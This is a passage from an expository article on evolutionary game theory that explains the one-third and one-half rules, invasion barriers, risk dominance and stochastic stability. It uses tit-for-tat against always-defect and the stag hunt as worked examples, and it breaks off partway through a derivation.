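# The one-third and one-half rules for the spread of cooperation in finite and structured populations

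## Two stable strategies, the barrier between them, and the role of chance

The one-third rule and the one-half rule are results in evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread through populations when their success depends on what others do. Both rules apply to populations with two strategies, such as reciprocal cooperation and constant defection, that each do best when common. The rules predict which strategy will prevail and whether the rarer one can take over starting from one individual. Under the right conditions, the prediction depends on a single number calculated from the payoffs.

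John Maynard Smith and George Price started evolutionary game theory in the 1970s. Classical game theory had assumed rational players who reason about each other's reasoning. Maynard Smith and Price replaced these players with a population and treated payoff as reproductive success, so that strategies with higher payoffs leave more offspring (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*). The same mathematics applies to culture if people tend to copy others who do better than they do.

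### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to a coordination game

Call the two strategies A and B. Four numbers describe every possible meeting:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | a | b |
| B earns | c | d |

The usual model of cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Two cooperators each get a reward R, and two defectors each get a punishment P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff" S, with T > R > P > S. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) uses R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. If A is cooperation and B is defection, the matrix is then a = 3, b = 0, c = 5, d = 1. Defection earns more than cooperation against both a cooperator (5 rather than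 3) and a defector (1 rather than 0), so the share of cooperators tends to fall whatever the mix of the population, even though a pair of cooperators earns three times as much as a pair of defectors.

Repetition changes the game. Suppose that the same two players meet for n rounds on average, and compare two strategies. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the partner's previous move. An always-defect player defects in every round. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 3 per round; two always-defectors earn 1 per round. In a mixed pair the tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round while the defector gets 5, and after that both defect and collect 1 for each of the remaining n − 1 rounds. With tit-for-tat as A and always-defect as B, the totals are

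a = 3n, b = n − 1, c = n + 4, d = n.

Since n is an average, it need not be a whole number. If another round follows each round with probability δ, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ) (García and Traulsen, 2025, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*), so δ = 0.6 gives 2.5 rounds and δ = 0.9 gives 10.

Against an always-defector, defecting is still the better reply, because n is more than n − 1. Against a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat is the better reply as soon as 3n > n + 4, which means n > 2. Beyond two rounds, then, each strategy is the best reply to itself. Any game with this property, a > c and d > b, is a coordination game. (The other possibilities are that one strategy beats the other everywhere, as in the one-shot dilemma, or that each does better when rare, in which case the two settle into a stable mixture.)

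*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) makes the same argument with slightly different payoffs and connects it to Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only together but a hare alone. Each hunter does best to hunt deer if the others do, and hare if they do not. In Skyrms's version of the dilemma the four payoffs are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and with a 0.6 chance of another round they become 7.5, 4, 7 and 5, which makes it a coordination game. Skyrms notes that cooperation can now sustain itself once it is common, but so can defection. A player who expects others to defect should still defect, so a population of defectors needs some other way to reach cooperation.

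### The invasion barrier

How common must A be before it pays? Let x be the share of A-players in a very large population in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet (a well-mixed population). An A-player then meets another A-player with probability x and a B-player with probability 1 − x, and likewise for a B-player, so the average payoffs are

A: ax + b(1 − x)
B: cx + d(1 − x).

They are equal when (a − c)x = (d − b)(1 − x). The left side is what A gains over B in meetings with A-players, and the right side is what A loses in meetings with B-players, each weighted by how often such meetings happen. Solving for x gives the invasion barrier:

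x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

In the running example d − b = 1 and a − c = 2n − 4, so x* = 1/(2n − 3).

| Average rounds n | a | b | c | d | Barrier x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 1/17 (about 0.06) |

The barrier falls as the number of rounds, n, increases, because tit-for-tat's loss against a defector stays fixed while its gain against another tit-for-tat player grows. Compared with defecting, tit-for-tat scores one point less against a defector, all of it lost in the first round, and 2n − 4 points more against a tit-for-tat player. At n = 2 the gain is zero and the barrier is at 1, so the game is not yet a coordination game. At n = 10 tit-for-tat does better than defection once more than about one player in seventeen uses it.

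When the share of A-players is above x*, they earn more than B-players and their share rises to 1. Below x*, B-players earn more and A disappears. These two ranges are the strategies' basins of attraction. B's basin runs from 0 to x*, so the barrier x* is also the size of that basin.

For an infinite population without chance, the standard description is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage:

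rate of change of x = x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d].

The square bracket is A's average payoff minus B's, and it is negative for every x below x*. In an infinite population, the share of one mutant, or even a hundred, is practically zero, so A starts below the barrier and its share falls. The same holds for a lone defector among reciprocators. Skyrms asks how a population gets from hare hunting to stag hunting under these dynamics, and answers that it can't. Earlier accounts of how cooperation began therefore added an assumption. Nowak and colleagues mention two, that several cooperators appear at the same time or that cooperators cluster in space.

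### What chance adds

Real populations are finite, so chance can carry a rare strategy over a barrier that it could not cross through its payoffs alone. The usual model is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced for genes and Nowak and colleagues adapted to games. The population always has N members, and each time step goes as follows.

1. Every individual has an average payoff from games with the other N − 1 members. Its fitness is 1 − w + w × (average payoff), where w, the selection intensity, is a number between 0 and 1.
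2. One individual reproduces. Traulsen and Hauert compare the draw to a roulette wheel on which each individual's field is as large as its fitness.
3. The offspring, which has its parent's strategy, takes the place of an individual drawn at random.

The number of A-players thus goes up by one, goes down by one or stays the same. Without mutation, the process eventually ends in all-A or all-B. A's fixation probability, ρ_A, is the probability that the descendants of a single A-mutant among B-players take over the whole population. B's fixation probability, ρ_B, is defined in the same way for a single B-mutant among A-players.

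A disadvantaged mutant can still take over by chance. Suppose one tit-for-tat player joins 99 always-defectors in the ten-round game, with w = 0.1. The mutant earns 9 per game and the defectors earn 10.04 on average, so their fitnesses are 1.80 and 1.90. Selection opposes the mutant only slightly. When the number of tit-for-tat players next changes, it rises to two with probability 0.486 and falls to zero with probability 0.514. Tit-for-tat has the advantage once there are eight tit-for-tat players. (The barrier of 1/17 would put this threshold at six, but nobody plays against themselves, so each tit-for-tat player has one fewer partner of its own kind.) The lineage reaches eight players before dying out about one time in nine. Its probability of taking over the whole population, ρ_A, is about 0.04.

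A neutral mutant, whose strategy does not affect its fitness, provides the benchmark for judging whether 0.04 is high or low. If w = 0, all fitnesses are equal and the population changes only through random births and deaths, which biologists call drift. Eventually everyone descends from one of the present N members. Each member is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N, here 0.01. The tit-for-tat mutant in the example is four times as likely to take over, although selection opposes it at first.

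Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, report a smaller effect in a related model where players sometimes make mistakes. One tit-for-tat mutant in a population of 100 with defectors as residents takes over with probability 0.013. Their model also includes unconditional cooperators, which replace tit-for-tat players because mistaken defections lead tit-for-tat players into long runs of retaliation against each other. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators. García and Traulsen warn that a hand-picked set of strategies can make cooperation look easier than it is. In their simulations, a set of three strategies modestly but noticeably overstated the level of cooperation compared with a set of all strategies that respond to the partner's last move. A contest between tit-for-tat and always-defect alone is a deliberate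 simplification, and its results apply only to that pair.

Selection intensity, w, matters much more in finite populations than in infinite ones. In the replicator equation, a smaller w slows change without moving the barrier. In the Moran process, w determines how far payoffs can override drift. At w = 1, fitness equals payoff. Under weak selection, with w close to 0, the game is one small influence among many on an individual's success. Traulsen and Hauert plot A's chance of taking over against its starting share, using a model in which players imitate each other, for a population of 50 with a barrier at 37.5 individuals. Without selection, the chance equals the starting share, so the plot is a straight line. As w increases, the line bends into a step, with almost certain extinction below the barrier and almost certain takeover above it.

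Population size has a similar effect. In a population of 1,000, the ten-round game puts the break-even point at 60 tit-for-tat players, and a lineage is far less likely to climb from one to 60 against selection than from one to eight. In *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, Chalub and Souza (2025) make this precise for the Moran process by letting the population grow while selection weakens more slowly than 1/N. In the limit, A almost surely dies out if it starts below x* and almost surely takes over if it starts above x*, with an even chance of either at exactly x*. Whether a large population behaves like an infinite one therefore depends on the product Nw. Drift has a real influence on the outcome when Nw is small, and Traulsen and Hauert place the one-third rule in that range.

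### Two questions and two rules

Once chance is in the model, "does evolution favour A?" has at least two meanings.

One criterion concerns a single invasion attempt. A is *favoured to invade* if ρ_A > 1/N, meaning that one A-mutant among B-players is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant would be. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) use "invading" more narrowly, for a first mutant that is fitter than the residents, and call takeover "replacing". The ten-round example meets their condition for replacing but not the one for invading.

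The other meaning is about the long run. Suppose mutants of both kinds keep appearing, but rarely. The population then spends nearly all its time as all-A or all-B, and occasionally a mutant's descendants take over and switch it from one to the other. If ρ_A > ρ_B, it takes fewer attempts on average for A to displace B than the reverse, so the population spends more of its time as all-A, and A is *favoured in the long run*. In Skyrms's stag hunt, hunting stag is not favoured in this sense. Hunting hare always yields a payoff of 3, while hunting stag yields 4 with a partner and 0 alone, so the barrier is 3/4. Chance moves the population in both directions, but when the chance variation is small, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

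For a coordination game in a large, well-mixed population under weak selection, the answers are these:

- **One-third rule:** A is favoured to invade exactly when x* < 1/3.
- **One-half rule:** A is favoured in the long run exactly when x* < 1/2, the condition that game theorists call risk dominance.

The one-third and one-half rules can disagree. Nowak (2006) points out in *Games in Finite Populations* that when the barrier is between 1/3 and 2/3, selection opposes takeover in both directions. Both ρ_A and ρ_B are then below 1/N, but one can still be larger than the other. In the running example, the barrier falls to 1/2 at an average of 2.5 rounds and to 1/3 at 3 rounds. At 2.8 rounds, x* is about 0.38. A lone tit-for-tat player is then less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, and a lone defector among tit-for-tat players is less likely still, so over a long enough time the population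 mostly plays tit-for-tat.

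## Risk dominance and the one-half rule in equilibrium selection

Economists came to the one-half rule from a different problem, predicting which of two equilibria people would end up in. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a coordination game, all-A and all-B are both equilibria, and anyone who deviates alone from either one does worse. Game theorists had developed many stricter definitions to rule out implausible equilibria, but Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, points out that none of them can rule out an equilibrium where deviating makes a player worse off, so choosing between all-A and all-B requires some further principle.

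### Risk dominance and payoff dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten supplied one in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), by comparing what a deviation costs. If both players play A, one who switches to B earns c instead of a and loses a − c. If both play B, one who switches to A loses d − b. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger loss, so A is risk-dominant when

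a − c > d − b.

Rearranging the terms gives a + b > c + d. Against a partner who plays A or B with equal probability, A earns (a + b)/2 on average and B earns (c + d)/2. The risk-dominant strategy is therefore the better choice for a player who has no idea what the partner will do. The invasion barrier is x* = (d − b)/[(a − c) + (d − b)], where d − b is the loss from deviating when everyone plays B and a − c is the loss from deviating when everyone plays A. The barrier is below 1/2 exactly when a − c is larger than d − b.

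All-A is payoff-dominant if a > d, but it may not be risk-dominant. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018) illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which two hunters can share a stag worth 10 or catch hares worth 3 to each of them. Hunting stag (A) earns 5 with a partner and 0 alone, and hunting hare (B) earns 3 either way, so a = 5, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 3. Stag is payoff-dominant. Hare is risk-dominant, because a hunter loses 3 by switching to stag when the partner hunts hare, but loses 2 by switching to hare when the partner hunts stag. The barrier is 3/5. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2.5 from stag and 3 from hare. Stag would be risk-dominant only if the stag were worth more than 12.

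In the running example, tit-for-tat is payoff-dominant for any number of rounds, because 3n is more than n. Its deviation loss is 2n − 4, against 1 for defection, so tit-for-tat is risk-dominant only if n > 2.5. Between 2 and 2.5 rounds, cooperation can sustain itself and yields three times the payoff, but defection is the safer choice. The cutoff depends on the payoffs. In Skyrms's version of the dilemma, which also lasts 2.5 rounds on average, the deviation loss is 0.5 for tit-for-tat and 1 for defection, so defection is risk-dominant.

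Stephen Morris, Rafael Rob and Hyun Song Shin (1995) generalised the idea. A strategy is p-dominant if it is the only best reply for a player who believes that the partner will use it with probability p or more. In a two-strategy coordination game, A is p-dominant for every p above x*. With four rounds, tit-for-tat is p-dominant for any p above 1/5. Risk dominance is the same as 1/2-dominance. In *The One-Third Law of Evolutionary Dynamics*, Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007) observe that the condition in the one-third rule is 1/3-dominance, and that risk dominance is equivalent to ρ_A > ρ_B under weak selection. A game with three or more strategies may have no 1/2-dominant strategy.

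Harsanyi and Selten's criterion concerns how two players reason. In 1993, several groups of economists derived the same inequality without assuming that players compare their losses from deviating.

### Best replies with rare mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studied a finite population whose members adjust their strategies over time. In a common version of the model, each of N players meets everyone else, and in every period some players can revise their strategies. A player who revises picks the best reply to what the others are currently playing, but with a small probability ε picks the other strategy by mistake.

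Without mistakes, the population would move to all-A or all-B, depending on which side of the barrier it started, and stay there. Mistakes let it get from any state to any other, so in the long run the share of time it spends in each state settles to a value that does not depend on where it started. A state is stochastically stable, in the terminology of Dean Foster and Peyton Young (1990), if this long-run share does not shrink to zero as ε does.

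Finding the stochastically stable state comes down to counting mistakes. Take 100 players in the three-round game, where the barrier is 1/3, and suppose that everybody defects. If ten of them play tit-for-tat by mistake, defecting is still the best reply and the ten go back to it. If 33 do so, a defector faces tit-for-tat in a third of its 99 partners and does equally well with either strategy, so best replies can carry the population the rest of the way. In the other direction, 66 tit-for-tat players have to defect by mistake before the rest have any reason to follow. In general the counts are about x*N to leave all-B and (1 − x*)N to leave all-A. For 100 players:

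| Average rounds n | Barrier x* | Mistakes needed to leave all-defect | Mistakes needed to leave all-tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2/3 | 66 | 33 |
| 2.5 | 1/2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 33 | 66 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 1/17 | 6 | 94 |

The smaller count decides because the probabilities of independent mistakes multiply. At three rounds, the chance of leaving all-defect is proportional to ε^33 and the chance of leaving all-tit-for-tat to ε^66. The population switches equally often in both directions over a long period, so the time it spends in each state is inversely proportional to the chance of leaving it. Apart from a factor that does not depend on ε,

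(time in all-tit-for-tat)/(time in all-defect) ≈ ε^33/ε^66 = 1/ε^33.

This ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, even if the two counts differ by only one mistake, so the rule has a sharp cutoff at 1/2. In the stag hunt with a barrier of 3/5, the hunters would end up hunting hare, even though they would all be better off hunting stag. Among 100 hunters, it takes about 60 mistakes to leave all-hare but only about 40 to leave all-stag.

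 This holds even though all of them would be better off hunting stag.

Young (1993) obtained the same result for players who see only a sample of recent play. In his model, as described by Weidenholzer, the players come from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and each picks a best reply to their sample. In two-strategy coordination games, they settle on the risk-dominant convention.

The outcome depends, however, on players responding to average payoffs against the whole population. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo instead let each individual meet just one random partner per period, and then had the population move towards whichever strategy had earned more. In the stag hunt, two stag hunters who happen to meet earn 5 each while everyone else earns 3, so two mistakes and a lucky pairing are enough to leave all-hare. Leaving all-stag takes many more mistakes. Each hare hunter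 can lower the payoff of at most one stag hunter, and in a population of 100, stag hunters still earn more than 3 on average until 29 players hunt hare. The payoff-dominant strategy is therefore stochastically stable. Miękisz shows that this depends on the order in which one takes the limits. If ε is small but fixed and the population is large enough, hare hunting prevails again, because the effects of random pairing average out.

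### Noisy choice when costly mistakes are rarer

In the mistake-counting model, a player is as likely to make an expensive mistake as a cheap one. Lawrence Blume (1993) instead used logit choice, in which the probability of a mistake falls with its cost. Let Δ be A's payoff advantage over B at the current share of A-players. A player who revises chooses A with probability

e^(Δ/η)/(1 + e^(Δ/η)),

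where η measures the noise. If Δ = 0 the choice is a coin toss. When η is small, a player picks a strategy that earns L less than the other with probability of about e^(−L/η).

The probabilities of successive mistakes multiply, so the losses in the exponents add up. The probability of reaching the barrier now depends on the total payoff that players give up on the way. The first player to switch from all-B to A gives up about d − b. The loss per switch falls linearly to zero at the barrier, so the total over x*N switches is about N × x*(d − b)/2, the area of a triangle. The total for leaving all-A is about N × (1 − x*)(a − c)/2.

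In the three-round game with 100 players, these totals are about 17 for leaving all-defect and 67 for leaving all-tit-for-tat. The second total is four times the first, whereas the number of mistakes was only twice as large. In general, the ratio of the two totals is the square of the ratio of the deviation losses. A positive number is above 1 exactly when its square is, so logit choice also leads to the one-half rule. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, express the condition as an integral, with A prevailing if its payoff advantage, averaged over all shares from 0 to 1, is positive. For ordinary payoffs, that average is (a + b − c − d)/2.

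### Slight uncertainty about the payoffs

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993) studied rational players who play once, in a model with no population and no mistakes. Each player has only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme called this a global game.

Suppose that a shared stag is still worth 5 to each hunter and a failed stag hunt 0, but that the hunters are unsure what a hare is worth. Each has an estimate with a small error, and thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. A hunter whose estimate is above 5 hunts hare whatever the other does. If a hunter's estimate is exactly 5, the other's is above 5 with probability 1/2, so the other hunts hare with probability at least 1/2, and hunting stag is worth at most 2.5. Hare is much better, and it is still better at an estimate of, say, 4.9. A hunter whose estimate is 4.9 can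 then expect anyone with a higher estimate to hunt hare, so the same reasoning applies to slightly lower estimates, and so on down. The argument stops only when the hare is worth no more than 2.5.

The argument also works upward from low values. A hunter who thinks a hare is worth 0 or less hunts stag whatever the other does, and the same reasoning then extends this choice to estimates up to 2.5. The only remaining strategy is to hunt stag if the estimate is below 2.5 and hare if it is above. Risk dominance also switches from stag to hare at 2.5, because 5 + 0 is less than twice the value of a hare once a hare is worth more than that. If a hare is worth 3, both hunters hunt hare even if they are nearly certain that they would do better hunting stag together.

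The argument works only if there could be extreme cases in which one choice is best whatever the partner does. If both hunters knew the exact value of a hare, and each knew that the other knew, the argument could not start and both equilibria would remain.

### Why selection is slow in a crowd and fast on a ring

Mailath and colleagues recognised a practical weakness in the mistake-counting result. If each of 100 players errs with probability 0.01, the chance that 33 of them err in the same period is about 10^−40. The expected wait is of order 1/ε^(x*N), which grows exponentially with the population size. Their example is the QWERTY keyboard. Many people consider it inefficient, but independent mistakes by typists are very unlikely to replace it in any reasonable time. In a large well-mixed population, the starting point can therefore determine behaviour over any practical timescale.

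Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed how much this depends on who meets whom. Put the players on a ring and let each play only with the two nearest neighbours, using one strategy for both. In the three-round game (a = 9, b = 2, c = 7, d = 3), the best reply depends on the neighbours as follows:

| Neighbours | Tit-for-tat earns | Defection earns | Best reply |
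|---|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 4 | 6 | Defection |
| One of each | 11 | 10 | Tit-for-tat |
| Two tit-for-tat players | 18 | 14 | Tit-for-tat |

One tit-for-tat neighbour is enough. Starting from all-defect, the change goes like this.

1. One player switches to tit-for-tat by mistake.
2. A neighbour gets to revise before that player does, and switches too. (Players revise at random times, so this has a fair chance of happening.)
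3. Each member of the pair now has a tit-for-tat neighbour, so neither goes back to defection.
4. The defectors at both ends of the pair also have one tit-for-tat neighbour, and switch when they revise. The block grows from two to four, then to six. If everyone revises once per period from then on, it fills a ring of 100 in 49 periods.

If everyone instead starts with tit-for-tat, a lone defector has two tit-for-tat neighbours and soon switches back. Even if many players defect by mistake, any two adjacent tit-for-tat players who remain will keep their strategy, and it will spread back around the ring. For tit-for-tat to disappear, mistakes must therefore break up every adjacent pair, which takes at least 50 of them in a ring of 100.

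The well-mixed population needed 33 mistakes to switch in one direction and 66 in the other, whereas the ring needs one and at least 50. The same strategy prevails, but the wait is now of order 1/ε, however large the ring. The same strategy wins because a player at the edge of a block has one neighbour of each kind and so compares a + b with c + d, which is the test for risk dominance. At 2.25 rounds, this player earns 8 from tit-for-tat and 8.5 from defection, so blocks of defectors grow instead.

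Weidenholzer extends the argument to a ring on which everyone has k neighbours, half on each side. A block of k/2 adjacent players using the risk-dominant strategy is then enough to start its spread, and undoing the spread takes at least one mistake for every k/2 + 1 players on the ring. The risk-dominant strategy is sure to be stochastically stable if N > (k/2 + 1)². With ten neighbours, five mistakes can start the spread, and the condition holds if the ring has more than 36 players.

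When players choose best replies, local interaction changes the speed of selection but not which strategy wins. If offspring instead inherit their behaviour and stay close to home, individuals interact with relatives. Van Cleve and Lehmann (2013), in *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations*, found that this can make the payoff-dominant strategy stochastically stable even when it is not risk-dominant.

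### How far a strategy can spread by contagion

A ring is an unusually simple network. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asked when a strategy can spread in the same way through networks in general. His populations are infinite, each player has a limited number of neighbours, and nobody makes mistakes. A player adopts A once a share of at least x* of the neighbours have adopted it. The contagion threshold of a network is the highest barrier at which A can still spread from some finite group to everyone. For tit-for-tat, each threshold translates into a minimum number of rounds:

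| Network | Contagion threshold | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Square grid, eight neighbours (diagonals included) | 3/8 | 2.83 |
| Hierarchy, two subordinates each | 1/3 | 3 |
| Square grid, four neighbours | 1/4 | 3.5 |
| Cubic grid, six neighbours | 1/6 | 4.5 |

On the four-neighbour grid, A cannot spread past a straight line drawn beyond the group that starts with A if the barrier x* is above 1/4. Every player on the far side starts with B and has at least three of four neighbours on that side, so none of them ever has a reason to switch. More generally, B survives in any group that starts out playing B if each member has more than a share 1 − x* of their neighbours inside the group.

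No network has a threshold above 1/2, and Morris proves this by counting links. Suppose x* is above 1/2 and A spreads from a finite group, with players adopting it one at a time. Call a link between an adopter and a non-adopter a border link; there are finitely many at the start. More than half of each new adopter's links are to earlier adopters, and these stop being border links, while its other links become border links. The total therefore falls by at least one with every adoption and reaches zero after finitely many adoptions. At that point no remaining player has a neighbour who plays A, so the spread stops with infinitely many players still playing B. On a line with x* below 1/2, each new adopter removes one border link and adds one, so the total stays constant and A keeps spreading.

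Only a risk-dominant strategy (or one exactly on the borderline) can spread by contagion, but the grid example shows that risk dominance is not always enough. Fast selection does not require contagion. Morris cites Young's 1998 result that if everyone belongs to a small, close-knit group, a population that makes occasional mistakes reaches the risk-dominant strategy quickly even where contagion is impossible, because each group can switch by itself.

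The analysis of contagion is closely related to the hunters' reasoning about the value of a hare. Morris notes that games among neighbours are formally equivalent to games in which players have different information. Hunters with similar estimates correspond to neighbours on a line, and the conclusion "hunt hare" spreads from one estimate to the next as a strategy spreads from one neighbour to the next.

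### Mistakes that depend on the situation

Bergin and Lipman (1996) raise a different objection in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. They argue that if mistakes are really experiments, people who are doing well should experiment less. In their example, a = 8, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 6, so A is payoff-dominant, B is risk-dominant, and the barrier is 3/5. If mistakes are equally likely in every state, the population spends nearly all its time in all-B. But players in all-A earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, so they have little reason to experiment.

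Suppose that the mistake rate is ε on B's side of the barrier and ε^α on A's side, with α above 1. Leaving all-B takes about 0.6N mistakes, so its probability is of order ε^(0.6N). Leaving all-A takes about 0.4N of the rarer mistakes, so its probability is of order ε^(0.4αN). All-A is harder to leave if 0.4α > 0.6, so in a large population any α above 3/2 reverses the prediction. Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes can be the long-run outcome with rare mistakes, given suitable mistake rates.

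This is a serious objection to mistake counting as a general method, but a moderate difference in caution is not enough to reverse the prediction. If players in all-A made mistakes a tenth or a hundredth as often as players in all-B, and that ratio stayed fixed as ε shrank, the original prediction would stand. It reverses only if the ratio of the all-B rate to the all-A rate grows without limit. Bergin and Lipman conclude that economists need an account of why mistakes happen. Logit choice is one such account, and it leaves the one-half rule intact, but it links mistakes to the payoff lost by making them, not to how satisfied players are.

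Weidenholzer credits In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Akos Valentinyi with a further defence, which uses the ring. On a ring of 100 players with two neighbours each, one mistake is enough to leave all-A in this game, while leaving all-B takes at least 50. Rarer mistakes in all-A could therefore reverse the outcome only if α were at least 50, and the required α grows with the size of the ring.

Mistake counting in a well-mixed population is also sensitive to strategies that no sensible player would use. Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong added a strategy that does worse than both A and B against every opponent, but hurts A-players far more than B-players. If the harm is large enough, one person using it by mistake makes B the best reply for the entire population, even if A was risk-dominant in the original game. On a ring, the mistake directly affects only that person's neighbours. They may switch to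 B, but if A is risk-dominant, it spreads back from the A-players further along.

### Attitudes to risk

All of these models assume that players care only about average payoffs. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the average with the entropic risk measure,

(1/β) × log(average of e^(β × payoff)),

which for β close to 0 is roughly the average payoff plus β/2 times its variance. Players with a positive β are risk-seeking and like a wide spread of payoffs; players with a negative β are risk-averse. The invasion barrier becomes

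x*(β) = (e^(βd) − e^(βb))/(e^(βa) − e^(βc) + e^(βd) − e^(βb)),

which is the old formula with e^(βa) in place of a, and so on. In a large enough population that plays best replies with rare mistakes, A prevails if this new barrier is below 1/2.

Tit-for-tat is the riskier strategy in the running example because its payoff is 3n or n − 1, depending on the partner, while a defector gets n + 4 or n. At 2.25 rounds, players who care only about average payoffs end up defecting, but risk-seeking players with β above about 0.15 end up with tit-for-tat. (A player with β = 0.15 values an even chance of 6.75 or 1.25 at about 4.55, above its average of 4.) Risk aversion favors defection. Even in the ten-round game, where the ordinary barrier is 1/17, a β below about −0.28 raises the barrier above 1/2, and the population ends up defecting.

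Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, sufficiently risk-seeking learners select the payoff-dominant equilibrium and sufficiently risk-averse learners select the safer one. Logit choice gives the same pattern, although the value of β at which the outcome changes may differ. The one-half rule still holds in the mistake-counting model, provided that it uses the payoffs players act on. Predictions based only on money or food are therefore unreliable, because the outcome can also depend on how people feel about risk. One exception is the game with a = 4, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 2, where A has both the higher equilibrium payoff and the better worst case, and a large population settles on it whatever its attitude to risk.

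## The one-third rule in a well-mixed population

Unlike players in the best-reply models, individuals in the Moran process don't choose their strategies. A strategy spreads when the individuals who have it leave more offspring. In 2004, Nowak and colleagues studied when a single A-mutant's descendants are more likely to take over such a population than a neutral mutant's. For weak selection, they found a condition that applies at every population size and becomes x* < 1/3 in a large population.

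### The probability of taking over

Suppose that i of the N individuals play A. Nobody plays against themselves, so the average payoffs are

A: F_i = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)]/(N − 1)
B: G_i = [ci + d(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1),

and the fitnesses are f_i = 1 − w + wF_i and g_i = 1 − w + wG_i. The number of A-players rises by one when an A-player's offspring replaces a B-player, and falls by one when a B-player's offspring replaces an A-player. Both events involve one of the i A-players and one of the N − i B-players, so these numbers cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. A fall is therefore g_i/f_i times as likely as a rise.

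Write φ_i for the probability that A takes over when it starts with i players, so that φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. At the next change the population moves to i + 1 or i − 1, which makes φ_i a weighted average of φ_(i+1) and φ_(i−1). Rearranging that average gives

φ_(i+1) − φ_i = (g_i/f_i)(φ_i − φ_(i−1)).

The first increment, φ_1 − φ_0, is ρ_A. The next one is ρ_A × g_1/f_1, the one after that is ρ_A × (g_1/f_1)(g_2/f_2), and so on. The N increments add up to 1, so

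ρ_A = 1/(1 + Σ_j Π_i g_i/f_i),

where j runs from 1 to N − 1 and each product runs from i = 1 to j. Taylor and colleagues derive this formula, which is exact for any selection intensity. It is hard to use directly, because finding when ρ_A exceeds 1/N means solving polynomials of a degree that grows with N.

### From the exact formula to one third

If w is small, g_i/f_i is close to 1 − w(F_i − G_i), and a product of such terms is close to 1 minus the sum of the w(F_i − G_i). A's advantage at i players, F_i − G_i, appears in every product that extends to i or beyond, and there are N − i of those. Hence

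1/ρ_A ≈ N − w Σ_i (N − i)(F_i − G_i).

A is favoured to invade when the sum is positive. The sum counts A's advantage or disadvantage N − 1 times when there is one A-player and once when there is one B-player.

The rest is arithmetic. Putting in the payoffs gives four sums, one for each letter. For a it is the sum of (N − i)(i − 1), which is N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6, and for b it is the sum of (N − i)², which is N(N − 1)(2N − 1)/6. The sums for c and d have the same form, and after the common factors cancel the condition is

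a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

In a large population only the terms with N matter, which leaves

a + 2b > c + 2d, or a − c > 2(d − b).

Since x* = (d − b)/[(a − c) + (d − b)], this condition is equivalent to x* < 1/3. A is risk-dominant if a player loses more by deviating from all-A (a − c) than from all-B (d − b). For selection to favour A's invasion, the first loss must be more than twice the second.

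For tit-for-tat against always-defect, the condition for a population of N works out to

n > 3 + 7.5/(N − 2).

| Population size N | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 |
| 5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.94 |
| 20 | 3.42 |
| 100 | 3.08 |
| Very large | 3 |

At N = 2 no number of rounds is enough, because the general condition becomes b > c, and tit-for-tat gets n − 1 while the defector gets n + 4. The partner whom a tit-for-tat player helps in the first round is also its only competitor. In a larger population, the defector's gain from that round counts for less because the defector also plays everyone else, and tit-for-tat players can play each other once there are at least two of them.

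### Why the number is one third

The algebra shows that the rule holds but gives little insight into why. Ohtsuki and colleagues explained it by counting whom players meet during an invasion.

Start with a neutral mutant. Most invasions fail early, so the population spends most of its time with few A-players. From the first mutant to extinction or takeover, it spends N/j time steps on average with exactly j of them. In many of those steps, however, an A-player replaces an A-player or a B-player replaces a B-player, and nothing changes. The probability that the number of A-players does change in a given step is 2j(N − j)/N². Multiplying the two gives the average number of effective steps at j:

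(N/j) × 2j(N − j)/N² = 2(N − j)/N.

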